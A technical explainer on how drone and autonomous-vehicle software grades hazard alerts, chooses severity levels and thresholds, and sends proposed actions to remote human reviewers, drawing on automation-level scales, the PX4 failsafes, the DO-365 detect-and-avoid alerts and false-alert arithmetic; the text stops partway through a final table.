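# How autonomous vehicles and drones grade alerts and propose actions for human review

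## The steps from an alert to a command

Software in autonomous vehicles and drones detects hazards and faults, rates how serious each one is and identifies possible responses. In many systems, the software then sends a proposed action to a remote reviewer, who can approve, reject or change it before the vehicle acts. The reviewer may be a drone's remote pilot, a remote assistant for driverless taxis or a technical supervisor in a control room.

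Suppose a multirotor drone is inspecting a pipeline, far from its base and out of its pilot's sight, when one of its motors begins to overheat. It can continue the inspection, which might finish the job or burn out the motor. It can fly back to base, which saves the drone if the motor lasts that long. It can land in a field that a survey team checked before the flight, which is nearer than the base, but someone will have to drive out and fetch it. Or it can land at once, which removes the danger of a failure in the air but means coming down on unknown ground. The best choice depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is, and the drone has to get from a temperature reading to one of these four actions while it is still flying.

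### From detection to record

In the first step, detection, software compares temperature readings from a sensor on the motor with the range expected under the motor's present load. When the readings leave that range, the software raises an alert, which is a signal that a hazard or fault exists or is coming. In this case, the alert records the motor, the reading and the time. The grading step then adds a severity level, the class that determines how fast and how strongly the system or a person must respond. The alert and its severity level go together to the planning software.

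The planner lists candidate actions, removes any that the drone cannot perform (it may no longer have enough battery to reach the base) and ranks the rest. It then sends the reviewer a proposal containing the preferred action, the alternatives, the reasons and the time by which an answer is still useful. The reviewer sends back a decision, but cattle may have wandered into the chosen field since the planner selected it. The system therefore checks the approved action against the drone's present state and fixed limits, such as airspace it may not enter, before sending a command to the flight controller. An audit record stores what the sensors showed, what the system proposed, what the reviewer answered and what the drone did throughout, so that others can reconstruct the event.

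*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes how information changes form between a road vehicle and its control centre. The vehicle encodes its sensor data for the network, and software at the operator's desk decodes the data and may alter them for display. The operator's answer goes through similar conversions on its way back. For example, if an operator clicks a few waypoints on a map, software may join them into a path before anything reaches the vehicle. Because software processes both the scene the operator sees and the answer the vehicle receives, an error in either can lead to a bad command even when the operator's decision is sound.

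The steps also overlap in time more than a list suggests. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) object to models of automation that treat work as sequential when much of it happens at once. The pipeline drone's motor keeps heating up while the pilot reads the proposal. A new reading may raise the severity level or show that the drone can no longer reach its base. The system then has to withdraw a proposal the pilot is still considering.

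### Why severity does not settle the action

An alert's severity level describes the hazard, but the choice of action also depends on circumstances such as the ground below, the battery, the weather and the value of the job. A severe alert can therefore leave the pilot less to decide than a mild one. If the motor is about to seize and the drone can't reach its base or the surveyed field, the alert is at its most severe, and the only sensible action is to land. If the motor is slightly warm and its temperature is steady, the alert is mild, but the drone could reasonably continue, return or land in the field. The choice then depends on how much the operator wants to finish the inspection today, which a temperature sensor can't measure.

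A grave alert is hard to handle when several options are still open, such as when a drone's motor is failing above a road and a field is just within reach. A second opinion is most useful in these cases, but they also leave the least time to get one.

Some systems link the two judgements with a fixed rule. *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, a page in the manual for the open-source drone autopilot PX4, lists the responses an operator can set for the loss of manual control: no action, loitering, returning, landing, disarming or terminating the flight. Such a rule acts quickly and is easy to test, and a person has in effect made the decision before take-off. Its weakness is that a person who chooses landing doesn't know what will be under the drone when the link fails.

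### Approval, veto, override and being told afterwards

A designer can give the reviewer several kinds of power over the same proposal. Under approval, the drone proposes landing in the surveyed field and does not set off until the pilot agrees. Under a veto, it announces that it will turn for the field after a set time, and does so unless the pilot forbids it. A designer can also have the drone land first and then notify the pilot by message. With an override, the pilot can take over or stop an action already under way, for example by halting the descent when a tractor comes into the camera's view.

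In practice, approval and veto differ when the pilot doesn't respond, perhaps because the pilot has stepped away or the radio link has dropped. A drone that needs approval continues as it was while the motor heats, so the designer has to add a fallback action that the system takes by itself if no answer arrives in time. If the pilot only has a veto, the drone carries out the proposed action even if it is wrong.

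Engineers usually place these arrangements on a ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Most later writers use the shortened wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The right-hand column below adds the reviewer's role.

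| Level | What the computer does | Reviewer's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses from the shortlist and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes up the suggestion or ignores it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person agrees | Approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for objection, then acts | Veto |
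| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Told afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Told afterwards, on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it so decides | Told afterwards, perhaps |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | None |

Override has no row in the table. It can accompany approval, a veto or an action that the system starts without being asked, provided that the person has a working link and knows that something is happening. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table lists no stop function, although its description of level 6 requires one, since the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". A designer who picks a level from the scale therefore still has to decide how a person can interrupt the action.

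PX4 gives the user time to veto most failsafe actions. According to the manual's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* page, the aircraft by default holds for a set number of seconds before starting the configured action, so the user can notice and override it. The operator can lengthen the delay for long flights, so that a brief loss of signal does not send the drone home, or set it to zero. At zero, the drone acts at once with no chance for a veto, which is level 7 if it also reports what it did. The delay has a drawback for the drone over the pipeline, because hovering keeps the hot motor under load for longer.

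Johnson and colleagues recall that the scale's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", though later uses suggest a broader scope. A whole drone therefore does not have one level. The 2000 version partly addressed this by separating four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) that a designer can automate to different degrees. The pipeline drone might measure temperatures and grade alerts without human approval but still need approval to land.

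They also object that a low level on the scale looks like more human control, even though whoever draws up the options can filter them. A person with no other source of information cannot know what is missing. If the planner's map lacks the surveyed field, the pilot picks freely among three actions and never learns of the fourth. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, later printed a nine-level version in which the computer at level 3 "prioritizes" the alternatives instead of narrowing them down, as in the older wording. This matters to a reviewer because a badly ranked option is still on the screen. Approval, veto and being told afterwards are levels 5, 6 and 7 in both versions.

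*Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes one imagined mission with different levels of human control. An underwater vehicle must pass through two intermediate points to reach its destination, despite strong currents and obstacles. In the fully autonomous version, the vehicle compares its progress with the schedule and, if it is late, replans the route or reorders the tasks. In the semi-autonomous version, it plots its own path and avoids collisions, but the operator decides how to rearrange the visits to make up lost time. Under full human control, the operator also judges how serious the trouble is and steers around it. Underwater links are slow and carry little data, so these vehicles can rarely contact an operator during a mission, and a design that depends on approval would often leave them waiting.

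### Remote assistance, remote driving and the minimal-risk condition

For road vehicles, it also matters whether a remote person advises the vehicle or drives it. Standard J3016, from the engineering society SAE International, supplies much of the vocabulary of automated driving. It defines remote assistance as "information or advice" that a remote human gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. It defines remote driving as performing some or all of the driving task remotely in real time, including braking, steering and accelerating. For example, a remote assistant may tell a robotaxi that it can pass a parked lorry, but the car still does the steering.

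Borderline cases between assisting and driving are common, and Shi and colleagues propose a test based on how the vehicle uses the person's input. They divide the driving software into sensing, planning and acting. The person is assisting if the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The equipment the person uses doesn't affect the classification. In their example, a vehicle stops because it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and the operator turns a steering wheel to show whether to go round it or over it. This counts as assistance as long as the software treats the wheel movement as information about the scene.

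By this test, a reviewer who approves a proposed manoeuvre is giving remote assistance. Override can involve remote driving, but it doesn't have to. Shi and colleagues report a separate category, drawn from earlier work, called "remote intervention", in which a person orders a safe stop or switches off the automated system without steering.

A vehicle that gets no usable help must still reach what SAE calls a minimal-risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. It gets there by performing a minimal-risk manoeuvre. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) defines the condition more strongly, as a stationary state that minimises crash risk, and this wording is easy to misread as a promise of safety. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational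 Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, warn that a stop can leave unacceptable risk. Members of the group had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes in a straight line on a city street with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and judged the strategy unsafe under their assumptions.

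The same article describes a risk of using remote help as a backup. An automated car reaches a construction site it cannot handle and calls an operator, who guides it in. If the connection then fails, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system is outside the conditions it was designed for, so neither can be relied on to bring the car to a proper stop. Brettin and colleagues argue that remote operation should extend only to places where the vehicle can still perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre with equipment dedicated to that purpose. The logic of their design argument is hard to fault, though they support it with a worked example rather than a road trial.

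A drone has no direct equivalent of a car stopped at the kerb, because hovering still uses the battery and the motors. A drone with a failing motor is stable only once it is on the ground.

### What review gains and what it costs

A person can correct errors that a machine cannot detect. In the case of the shadow on the road, an operator can glance at the scene and free a car that would otherwise sit in traffic. But human review takes time. Writing about air traffic control, Sheridan asks whether a controller alerted by automation to a possible collision will have enough time to drop another task, understand the situation, decide what to do and radio the aircraft. He writes that people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, and that this sometimes takes much longer than designers expect.

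Reviewers also let bad proposals through. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while answering air traffic control clearances. Each clearance involved a conflict, because either its goals were incompatible or the automation implemented it wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict and so failed to stop the proposed action, especially under time pressure or when the fault lay in the implementation. Remote reviewers may do better or worse than airline pilots on a flight deck. Still, the results suggest that a drone pilot would more readily notice that "return to base" is the wrong action than that the return route contains a wrong waypoint, which is one reason to keep a machine check after the human one.

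A reviewer can also err by overruling the software. Shi and colleagues describe an assistant who tells a vehicle that an area is drivable after its software has detected an object there. The software may then disregard the object, which weakens its collision avoidance. They conclude that someone must watch continuously whenever an assistant sends a vehicle beyond the conditions its software can handle. In their scheme, the vehicle can also verify, replan or override the assistant's input.

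## Defining the severity levels

Before software can grade an alert, a designer has to decide what the grades measure. An overheating motor could count as severe because little time remains before it seizes, because a crash would do a lot of damage, because a seizure is likely, or because the pilot has to act. These criteria often produce different grades for the same alert. If the designer doesn't specify which one applies, two people can interpret the same level differently.

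### Time, harm, probability and response

Suppose the pipeline drone raises three alerts (the figures are invented). One of its motors will probably seize in about four minutes. Its camera has stopped recording. A light aircraft will pass in 40 seconds, probably at a safe distance, though a slight turn would bring it dangerously close. Ranking the alerts by time left puts the aircraft first and the camera last. Ranking by probability reverses that order, because the camera has already failed. Ranking by possible harm puts the aircraft first again, because it has people on board. Yet the pilot may only need to watch the aircraft, while the motor requires a decision within minutes.

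The most useful criterion for setting a deadline is the time left until the last moment an action would still work, not the time until the accident. If the motor has four minutes left and the surveyed field is three minutes away, the pilot has one minute to decide. Designers of detect-and-avoid systems likewise set alert times that allow for the pilot's response, the aircraft's manoeuvre and equipment delays, as Fern, Rorie and colleagues explain in *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations in the Terminal Environment* (2018). The drawback is that ranking alerts by deadline alone ignores the stakes, so a camera whose memory card fills up in 20 seconds would outrank the motor.

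Harm is hard to grade at the moment of the alert because it depends on what happens next. A drone that falls into an empty field costs its owner money, but the same drone could kill someone if it fell on a road. Designers can avoid this problem by grading each type of fault in advance by its worst plausible outcome, but then many faults end up near the top of the scale. Probability is hard to estimate for a new aircraft because it has little failure history. The estimate also changes with every sensor reading, so a severity level based on it can fluctuate.

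Grading by the required response avoids some of this, because a designer can write the response down, train people in it and test whether they do it. The designer still has to specify who or what responds. When a motor fails on a six-motor drone, the flight controller may rebalance the other five within a fraction of a second. That response is as urgent as any in the system, but the pilot may only need to know that it happened. An alert like this needs one level for the flight controller and a lower one for the pilot.

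### Warning, caution and advisory

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets three levels of crew alert for large aeroplanes, based on how urgently the crew must know about a condition and respond to it. The rule, *14 CFR 25.1322*, amendment 131, took effect in January 2011.

| Level | Awareness | Response | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red |
| Caution | Immediate | Subsequent | Amber or yellow |
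| Advisory | Required | May be required later | Any except red or green |

The definitions don't mention the size or probability of the harm, but engineers consider both when deciding whether a condition needs an immediate response. On the pipeline drone, a motor about to seize would produce a warning. A motor that is hot and getting hotter would produce a caution, because the pilot needs to know now but has time to compare landing in the field with returning to base. A slightly warm motor with a steady temperature would produce an advisory.

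The rule also requires warnings and cautions to attract attention through at least two senses, for example with a light and a tone. It limits the use of red, amber and yellow on the flight deck for anything other than alerts. Every alert must give the crew enough information to identify the condition and decide what to do, if anything. It must also disappear once the condition ends.

The rule covers flight decks, not remote pilots' workstations, but the US standard for detect-and-avoid systems draws on it. *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability* (Fern, 2016), a white paper for the standards committee, checks the proposed drone alerts against the FAA's definitions of caution and warning.

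### Putting a number on "well clear"

Pilots on board an aircraft must keep "well clear" of other traffic, and they judge the distance by looking out of the window. Remote pilots cannot do this, so the software needs a definition of "well clear" that it can calculate. RTCA, a US non-profit that writes technical standards for aviation, provided one in its standard DO-365.

Under this definition, two aircraft lose well clear when they are too close vertically and horizontally at the same time. *Detect & Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems* (Muñoz, 2015) defines both conditions. The aircraft are too close vertically when less than 450 feet of height separates them. They are too close horizontally if they are already within 0.66 nautical miles (about 4,000 feet) of each other, or if they are on course to pass within that distance and a quantity called modified tau has dropped below 35 seconds.

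Tau is the distance between two aircraft divided by the speed at which they are closing, so for a head-on encounter it is simply the time until they meet. It works badly when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 10 knots, tau does not fall to 35 seconds until the aircraft are about 590 feet apart, and a small turn at that distance could cause a collision. Modified tau corrects for this by building in a minimum distance:

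modified tau = (D² − r²) / (r × ṙ)

Here r is the current horizontal distance between the aircraft, D is the 0.66-mile limit and ṙ is the rate at which r is changing. When the aircraft are more than 0.66 miles apart, D² − r² is negative. If they are approaching each other, ṙ is also negative, so the result is a positive time. If they are flying apart, ṙ is positive and the result is negative. The test counts only values between zero and 35 seconds, so departing traffic does not trigger it.

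Modified tau reaches zero when the aircraft are 0.66 nautical miles apart, rather than when they touch. This correction makes little difference at long range and high speed, but for the aircraft overtaking at 10 knots, it moves the well-clear boundary from a tenth of a nautical mile to 0.71 nautical miles.

### The three detect-and-avoid alerts

A detect-and-avoid system alerts the pilot while there is still time to stay well clear of other aircraft. The table below gives the three alert levels from the first edition of DO-365, as Rorie, Monk and colleagues presented them in the slides for the 2018 NASA study by Fern and colleagues. All three levels use thresholds of 0.66 nautical miles and 35 seconds of modified tau.

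| Level | Height threshold | Time before predicted loss | Spoken alert | What the pilot should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | 700 ft | 55 s | "Traffic, Monitor" | Watch the other aircraft; the present course should need no correction |
| Corrective | 450 ft | 55 s | "Traffic, Avoid" | Agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control |
| Warning | 450 ft | 25 s | "Traffic, Maneuver Now", twice | Manoeuvre at once and notify air traffic control as soon as practicable |

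The corrective and warning levels apply to the same hazard and differ only in how much time is left. The preventive level covers the same time ahead as the corrective level but a larger vertical distance between the aircraft, so it includes traffic that will pass safely above or below unless one of the aircraft climbs or descends.

The paper by Fern and colleagues, from the same study, has a different preventive row, with a passing distance of 0.66 to 1.0 nautical miles, a height of 450 to 700 feet and no time limit. An aircraft at the same height that will pass 0.8 nautical miles to one side would trigger a preventive alert under the paper's figures but not under the slides' figures. The corrective and warning rows are the same in both.

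The spoken instructions depend on a controller being available. According to a standard in GlobalSpec's online catalogue, a pilot who is not in contact with air traffic control has discretion to manoeuvre against the other traffic.

NASA's DAIDALUS software (Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) turns these definitions into alerts. It is a free reference version of the functions that DO-365 requires, which manufacturers can build on or compare with their own. At each update, it uses the positions and velocities of the drone and every nearby aircraft to project their paths forward in straight lines. For each aircraft and each level, it calculates the time left before that level's thresholds are crossed. According to Muñoz, the software then returns the most severe level whose time to violation is shorter than its alerting time.

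NASA's engineers specified the core algorithms in a formal language and used a verification tool to prove properties of them. For example, Muñoz notes that both aircraft in an encounter reach the same conclusion about whether they are well clear, and that on straight courses they stop being well clear at most once. The proofs do not cover the quality of the sensor data. According to NASA's documentation, the program that calls the DAIDALUS software is responsible for filtering and merging that data.

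According to the same documentation, DAIDALUS returns 0 for no alert, 1 for a preventive alert, 2 for corrective and 3 for warning, but it returns a negative number if the request refers to an aircraft that is not on its list. A display program that shows an alert only when the value is above zero would treat that error as no alert.

### A head-on encounter at 300 knots

In this invented encounter, a drone and a light aircraft fly straight towards each other at the same height, closing at 300 knots. That is five nautical miles a minute, or one-twelfth of a mile each second. The miss distance is zero and so is the height difference, which means that well clear ends when modified tau falls to 35 seconds. Setting the formula equal to 35 gives

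r² − 2.917r − 0.4356 = 0

and the positive solution is r = 3.06 nautical miles.

When the aircraft are 7 miles apart, they have 3.94 miles to close before they lose well clear. At one-twelfth of a mile per second this takes 47 seconds, which is between 55 and 25 seconds, so the alert is corrective. The corrective alert begins at 7.64 miles, and the warning begins at about 5.14 miles, 25 seconds before the loss of well clear. The pilot therefore has 30 seconds before the warning to call the controller and agree on a turn. Fern and colleagues cite earlier research in which this coordination took roughly 10 to 15 seconds.

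The severity levels depend on the time left before the aircraft lose well clear, which is shorter than the time until they would meet. At 7 miles, the aircraft are 84 seconds from meeting and modified tau is 83 seconds, but they will lose well clear in 47 seconds. A warning issued 25 seconds before loss of well clear therefore comes about 62 seconds before the aircraft would meet, which leaves time for a slow pilot to react or for a separate collision-avoidance system to act.

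The distances change with closing speed, while the times between levels stay the same:

| Closing speed | Corrective alert begins | Warning begins | Well clear lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 knots | 1.93 nmi | 1.43 nmi | 1.01 nmi |
| 300 knots | 7.64 nmi | 5.14 nmi | 3.06 nmi |
| 600 knots | 15.07 nmi | 10.07 nmi | 5.91 nmi |

A severity level based on distance alone would give pilots different amounts of time to respond. With a warning fixed at 5 nautical miles, a pilot would have five minutes before meeting an aircraft closing at 60 knots but 30 seconds at 600 knots. The thresholds also assume perfect sensors. DAIDALUS has settings that enlarge them to allow for certain sensor errors, so a real system would alert somewhat earlier.

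Because the software projects each flight path as a straight line, an alert can skip a level when an aircraft turns, climbs or descends. Suppose the light aircraft is 600 feet higher than the drone and flying level. The drone's pilot gets a preventive alert at 7.64 miles, and it would stay preventive if nothing changed. At 5 miles the light aircraft starts to descend at 1,000 feet a minute. The software now projects that in 23 seconds the aircraft will fail the horizontal test with only about 210 feet of height between them. The alert jumps from preventive to warning, so the pilot doesn't get the 30 seconds for talking to the controller. In the NASA study, which simulated approaches to an airport, 29% of the aircraft that triggered a warning had spent no time at the corrective level.

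### Later editions and other standards

The figures above date from the first edition of DO-365, which RTCA published in May 2017. That edition excluded take-off and landing. The catalogue lists DO-365C, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022), as the current edition. It covers approach and departure in several classes of airspace but still excludes the traffic pattern that pilots fly by eye around an airport. According to RTCA, an earlier revision added a well-clear definition for non-cooperative aircraft (those without a working transponder). Edition C added optical and infrared sensors and, by RTCA's account, set standards for alerts through all phases of flight. Designers therefore now have to consider more than the 0.66-mile, 35-second definition of well clear.

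*RTCA updates UAS DAA safety standards*, from Unmanned Airspace, reports that RTCA has since released an amendment, DO-365C Change 1. A September 2024 FAA status report listed a new edition, DO-365D, with a date of 31 December 2024. At the time, the FAA did not plan to revise its own approval standard for this equipment to match, but it was open to manufacturers proposing DO-365D as a way to show compliance.

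Europe has a separate standard, ED-271A. sUAS News, in *ED-271A Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards for Detect and Avoid [Traffic]* (2024) lists among the standard's main changes updated alerting requirements and the assumed behaviour of a remote pilot who receives an alert. That assumption should be part of a severity level's definition, because twenty-five seconds is enough only if the pilot turns promptly and does not call the controller first.

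DO-365C excludes small drones flying below 400 feet, so none of this would apply to one inspecting a pipeline at that height. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023) covers aircraft up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots.

### Weather levels set by each operator

Another aircraft 40 seconds away is a problem for any drone, but wind of 30 knots may be routine for one drone and beyond the limits of another. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (Kandoria, Kim and Samyal, 2026) therefore presents a method that lets each operator set the weather thresholds. The method checks flight plans before departure, mainly for short trips by small, highly automated aircraft. It divides the air into a three-dimensional grid and grades the weather in each cell. The grade is advisory when conditions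 call for more awareness, caution when they approach the aircraft's performance limits, and warning when they exceed its safe operating limits.

The paper gives default thresholds drawn from aviation and meteorological standards, and a second set for one type of small aircraft. It describes the second set as preliminary and recommends that operators set their own thresholds using flight tests and the manufacturer's guidance.

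| Condition | Default: advisory / caution / warning | Small aircraft: advisory / caution / warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wind (knots) | 20 / 35 / 50 | 15 / 25 / 35 |
| Rain (mm per hour) | 2.5 / 7.6 / 50 | 1 / 2.5 / 7.6 |
| Visibility (statute miles) | 5 / 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 / 0.5 |

A 40-knot wind is a caution under the default limits but a warning for the small aircraft. Visibility of one mile is a warning by default but only a caution for the small aircraft. A control room that handles several types of drone could therefore receive different levels for the same weather. Each level would be right for its own aircraft, but a reviewer who switches between aircraft would need to see the limit as well as the level.

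A weather level measures how bad conditions are relative to the aircraft's limits. Unlike a detect-and-avoid alert, it does not rise as the aircraft gets closer. A separate calculation determines whether the aircraft will be in the affected area when those conditions occur. Kandoria and colleagues tested that calculation with forecast data for Houston. They designed a route that passed the check when the aircraft kept exactly to schedule, reaching the end of its first leg after 600 seconds, just as one hazard became active. When they allowed for 139 seconds of uncertainty in the arrival time, the software found a conflict. Because they built the route to produce this result, the test shows how a late arrival can create a conflict but does not measure how often this happens.

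When several conditions occur in one cell, the overall level is that of the worst one. This rule is simple, and a milder condition never hides a more severe one. But a cell with caution-level wind and good visibility gets the same overall level as one where both wind and visibility are at caution level. The paper states that strong wind together with poor visibility is much more dangerous than either alone, so the rule misses this added danger. The paper partly addresses the problem by keeping the separate levels for each cell and drawing areas with different combinations as separate hazards. Operators can find the combination by looking at these details, but not by filtering on overall level.

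### How levels go wrong

Designers can easily add more levels than anyone can use. In an earlier NASA scheme, which Fern describes, the pilot's display had two levels below the corrective alert. The lower one, a "proximate" alert, meant that no loss of well clear was predicted but that a change of course or height could raise the level. The preventive alert above it meant the same, except that the level could change immediately. Neither alert required the pilot to manoeuvre. The first edition of DO-365 kept the preventive alert and dropped the proximate one. In its place, the display uses a silent symbol to mark traffic that limits where the drone could safely turn.

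A single level can also cover situations that need different responses. In a still older scheme, one alert covered the whole period from about 70 seconds before the loss of well clear until the loss itself. At the start of that period the pilot had time to call the controller, but by the end the only sensible response was to turn, and the alert did not indicate the change. It also used the same spoken words, "Traffic, Traffic", as the level below, which did not predict a loss.

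Fern argues that a separate warning level solved this, and pilots' behaviour in NASA's simulations fits that argument. Pilots got a controller's approval before 65% of the manoeuvres they made after corrective alerts and 23% of those they made after warnings, compared with 34% under the single alert. The displays also differed in other ways between the simulations, so the extra level may not account for the whole change. Fern and colleagues later hid one or two of the levels from pilots flying near an airport and found no significant difference in response times, but that study had only 18 pilots and a very high rate of alerts.

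The preventive alert is hard to classify. Fern's white paper groups it with the caution-level alerts, which the FAA's rule reserves for conditions that need a subsequent response. But the pilot is told only to monitor the traffic, not to manoeuvre, so by the rule's wording the alert looks more like an advisory.

Kandoria and colleagues' weather scheme has a similar gap. The paper defines a conflict as any overlap in space and time between the flight path and a hazard, whatever its level, so a flight plan that crosses an advisory area fails the automatic check just as one that crosses a warning area does. The levels may still help a planner who looks at the map. Of the 33 hazards in the Houston data, 24 were advisories, eight were warnings and one was a caution, the middle level. One set of weather data is not enough to show that the middle level is unnecessary, but an operator who saw the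 same pattern over a year would have reason to question whether it was needed.

A subtler mistake is to combine likelihood and harm in one number. Suppose a designer scores each from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. If a motor seizure above a road gets 5 for harm and 1 for likelihood, and a camera dropout gets 1 for harm and 5 for likelihood, both alerts get the same level. Yet the pilot might want to move the drone away from the road at once, and could leave the camera until after landing. Multiplying the scores is also doubtful because a harm of 5 isn't necessarily five times as bad as a harm of 1, and could be ten thousand times as bad.

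Multiplying likelihood by harm can be reasonable when both are real quantities. A 1% chance of losing £200,000 and a 50% chance of losing £4,000 both have an expected cost of £2,000, and an operator deciding how much to spend on prevention might treat them alike. The pilot still needs to see the two figures separately. If their product doubles during a flight, the fault may have become twice as likely or the drone may have drifted over something twice as valuable, and each requires a different response. It is safer to base the severity level on how soon someone must respond, and to show the likelihood and possible harm beside it.

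Detect-and-avoid levels leave out likelihood almost entirely, since the straight-line projection either predicts a loss of well clear or doesn't. This keeps the levels easy to understand, but it means a tiny change in the projected path can change the alert. Under the slides' figures, an aircraft at the same height can trigger a full warning if it is on course to pass at 0.65 nautical miles, but triggers nothing at 0.67. The difference is about 120 feet, which may be less than the sensor's error. DAIDALUS can account for the estimated error in each position and speed when it calculates an alert. For small drones, ASTM plans guidance on how to comply with new, probabilistic definitions of the loss of well clear.

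## Setting thresholds: false alerts and missed alerts

After defining the severity levels, a designer has to choose the reading or prediction that triggers each alert. Suppose the pipeline drone's motors normally run at up to 90°C and seize at about 130°C (invented figures). An alert at 95°C might give the pilot ten minutes to find a landing place, but it will also sound on hot afternoons when the motor is fine. An alert at 120°C will rarely be false, but it might leave the pilot only a minute.

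A threshold's hit rate is the share of dangerous situations that trigger an alert in time, and its false-alert rate is the share of harmless situations that trigger one. Lowering the threshold to 95°C increases both. Unlike moving the threshold, a better sensor or prediction can improve one rate without worsening the other.

The same trade-off applies to alerts about other aircraft, because predicted positions get less accurate the further ahead they are. An aircraft flying at 120 knots covers two nautical miles in a minute. If the drone's software has the aircraft's heading wrong by three degrees, the predicted position will be off to one side by about 265 feet after 25 seconds and about 640 feet after 60 seconds. Alerting 60 seconds ahead instead of 25 will therefore produce more alerts for aircraft that were never going to come close.

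### Why most alerts can be false

In an invented example, a drone has 1,000 encounters with other aircraft, of which 10 are dangerous. Its alerting system detects 99% of the dangerous encounters and raises a false alert in 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59.4 | 940.6 | 1,000 |

About 59 alerts sound, and only one in six is real. The system's maker could truthfully advertise 99% detection, but a pilot who hears an alert needs to know how likely that alert is to be real. The answer also depends on how rare danger is:

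share of alerts that are real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of encounters that are dangerous, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alert rate. If only one of 1,000 encounters were dangerous, the same system would raise about 51 alerts, of which one would be real. A test with many dangerous encounters therefore makes alerts look more trustworthy than they will be in service.

In the original example, half the alerts would be real if the false-alert rate fell from 5% to 1% and the detection rate stayed the same. But raising the threshold to reach 1% will also lower the detection rate. If the detection rate drops to 90%, nine of about 19 alerts will be real, but the system will miss one dangerous encounter in ten instead of one in a hundred.

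Which setting is better depends on what each error costs. An alert is worth raising when the probability of danger in that encounter exceeds

cost of a false alert / (cost of a false alert + cost of a missed alert)

If a missed alert is 999 times as bad as a false one, the system should alert whenever the probability of danger is above 0.1%, so a low share of real alerts doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong. The same reasoning can justify several thresholds for one hazard. Asking a pilot to watch an aircraft does little harm if the alert is false, so the system can do it on weak evidence, but an emergency landing needs stronger evidence.

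This calculation wrongly treats every false alert as equally harmful. A pilot who has found five alerts in six to be false has reason to check the next one before acting, finish another task first or turn down the sound, a response known as the cry-wolf effect. Checking can be sensible if the pilot has a camera view and a few minutes to spare, but with 25 seconds left it uses time needed for the turn. A threshold that gives ten more seconds of warning doesn't help if the extra false alerts make the pilot respond ten seconds later.

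### What counts as a false alert

Detect-and-avoid systems aim to prevent a loss of well clear, which is much more common than a near collision. Wu, Lee and Cone (2019) measured both in *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations*, which compared four possible definitions of well clear for encounters with aircraft that have no working transponder. They combined planned drone missions with 21 days of radar recordings of aircraft flying under visual rules. None of the simulated aircraft took avoiding action, and 434 encounters led to a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically).

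| Candidate | Horizontal distance | Modified tau | Losses of well clear | Share that became near collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 ft | 15 s | 8,120 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 2,200 ft | 0 s | 8,170 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 1,500 ft | 15 s | 6,200 | 7.0% |
| 4 | 2,500 ft | 25 s | 11,020 | 3.9% |

(The last column is calculated from the counts.) Under the first definition, a system that predicted every loss of well clear perfectly would have raised 8,120 alerts. In about 7,700 of those cases, the aircraft would have missed each other by more than the near-collision distance anyway. The alerts would still have been correct, because a remote pilot has a duty to stay well clear. But a pilot who judges alerts by whether a collision was coming may think 19 out of 20 were false.

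Wu and colleagues also added a margin to the definition by setting the software to alert for aircraft predicted to pass within about 1.5 times the well-clear distance. Under the first candidate definition, an aircraft on course to pass at 2,500 feet would trigger an alert despite staying outside the 2,000-foot limit. The designer accepts such alerts because the other aircraft might turn slightly or the sensor might be slightly wrong.

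In the same briefing, Edwards and Chen of Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, simulated a million encounters in which a model pilot did respond to the alerts. They calculated an alert ratio, which is the number of alerts for each near collision that would have happened without any avoidance. On their chart, the ratio is between roughly 60 and 160, depending on the definition of well clear.

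Their results also give a designer who cares mainly about near collisions little reason to prefer the larger of two zones. The first and third candidates have the same time setting, but the first has a horizontal limit of 2,000 feet instead of 1,500 and produced more alerts. Avoidance cut near collisions to 2.1% of their original number under the first definition and 2.7% under the third, a difference that was not statistically significant. Losses of well clear fell to 9% and 11% of their original numbers, though each percentage refers to a different boundary.

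### Measuring late, missed and short alerts

Wu and colleagues used five measures to compare alert settings:

| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
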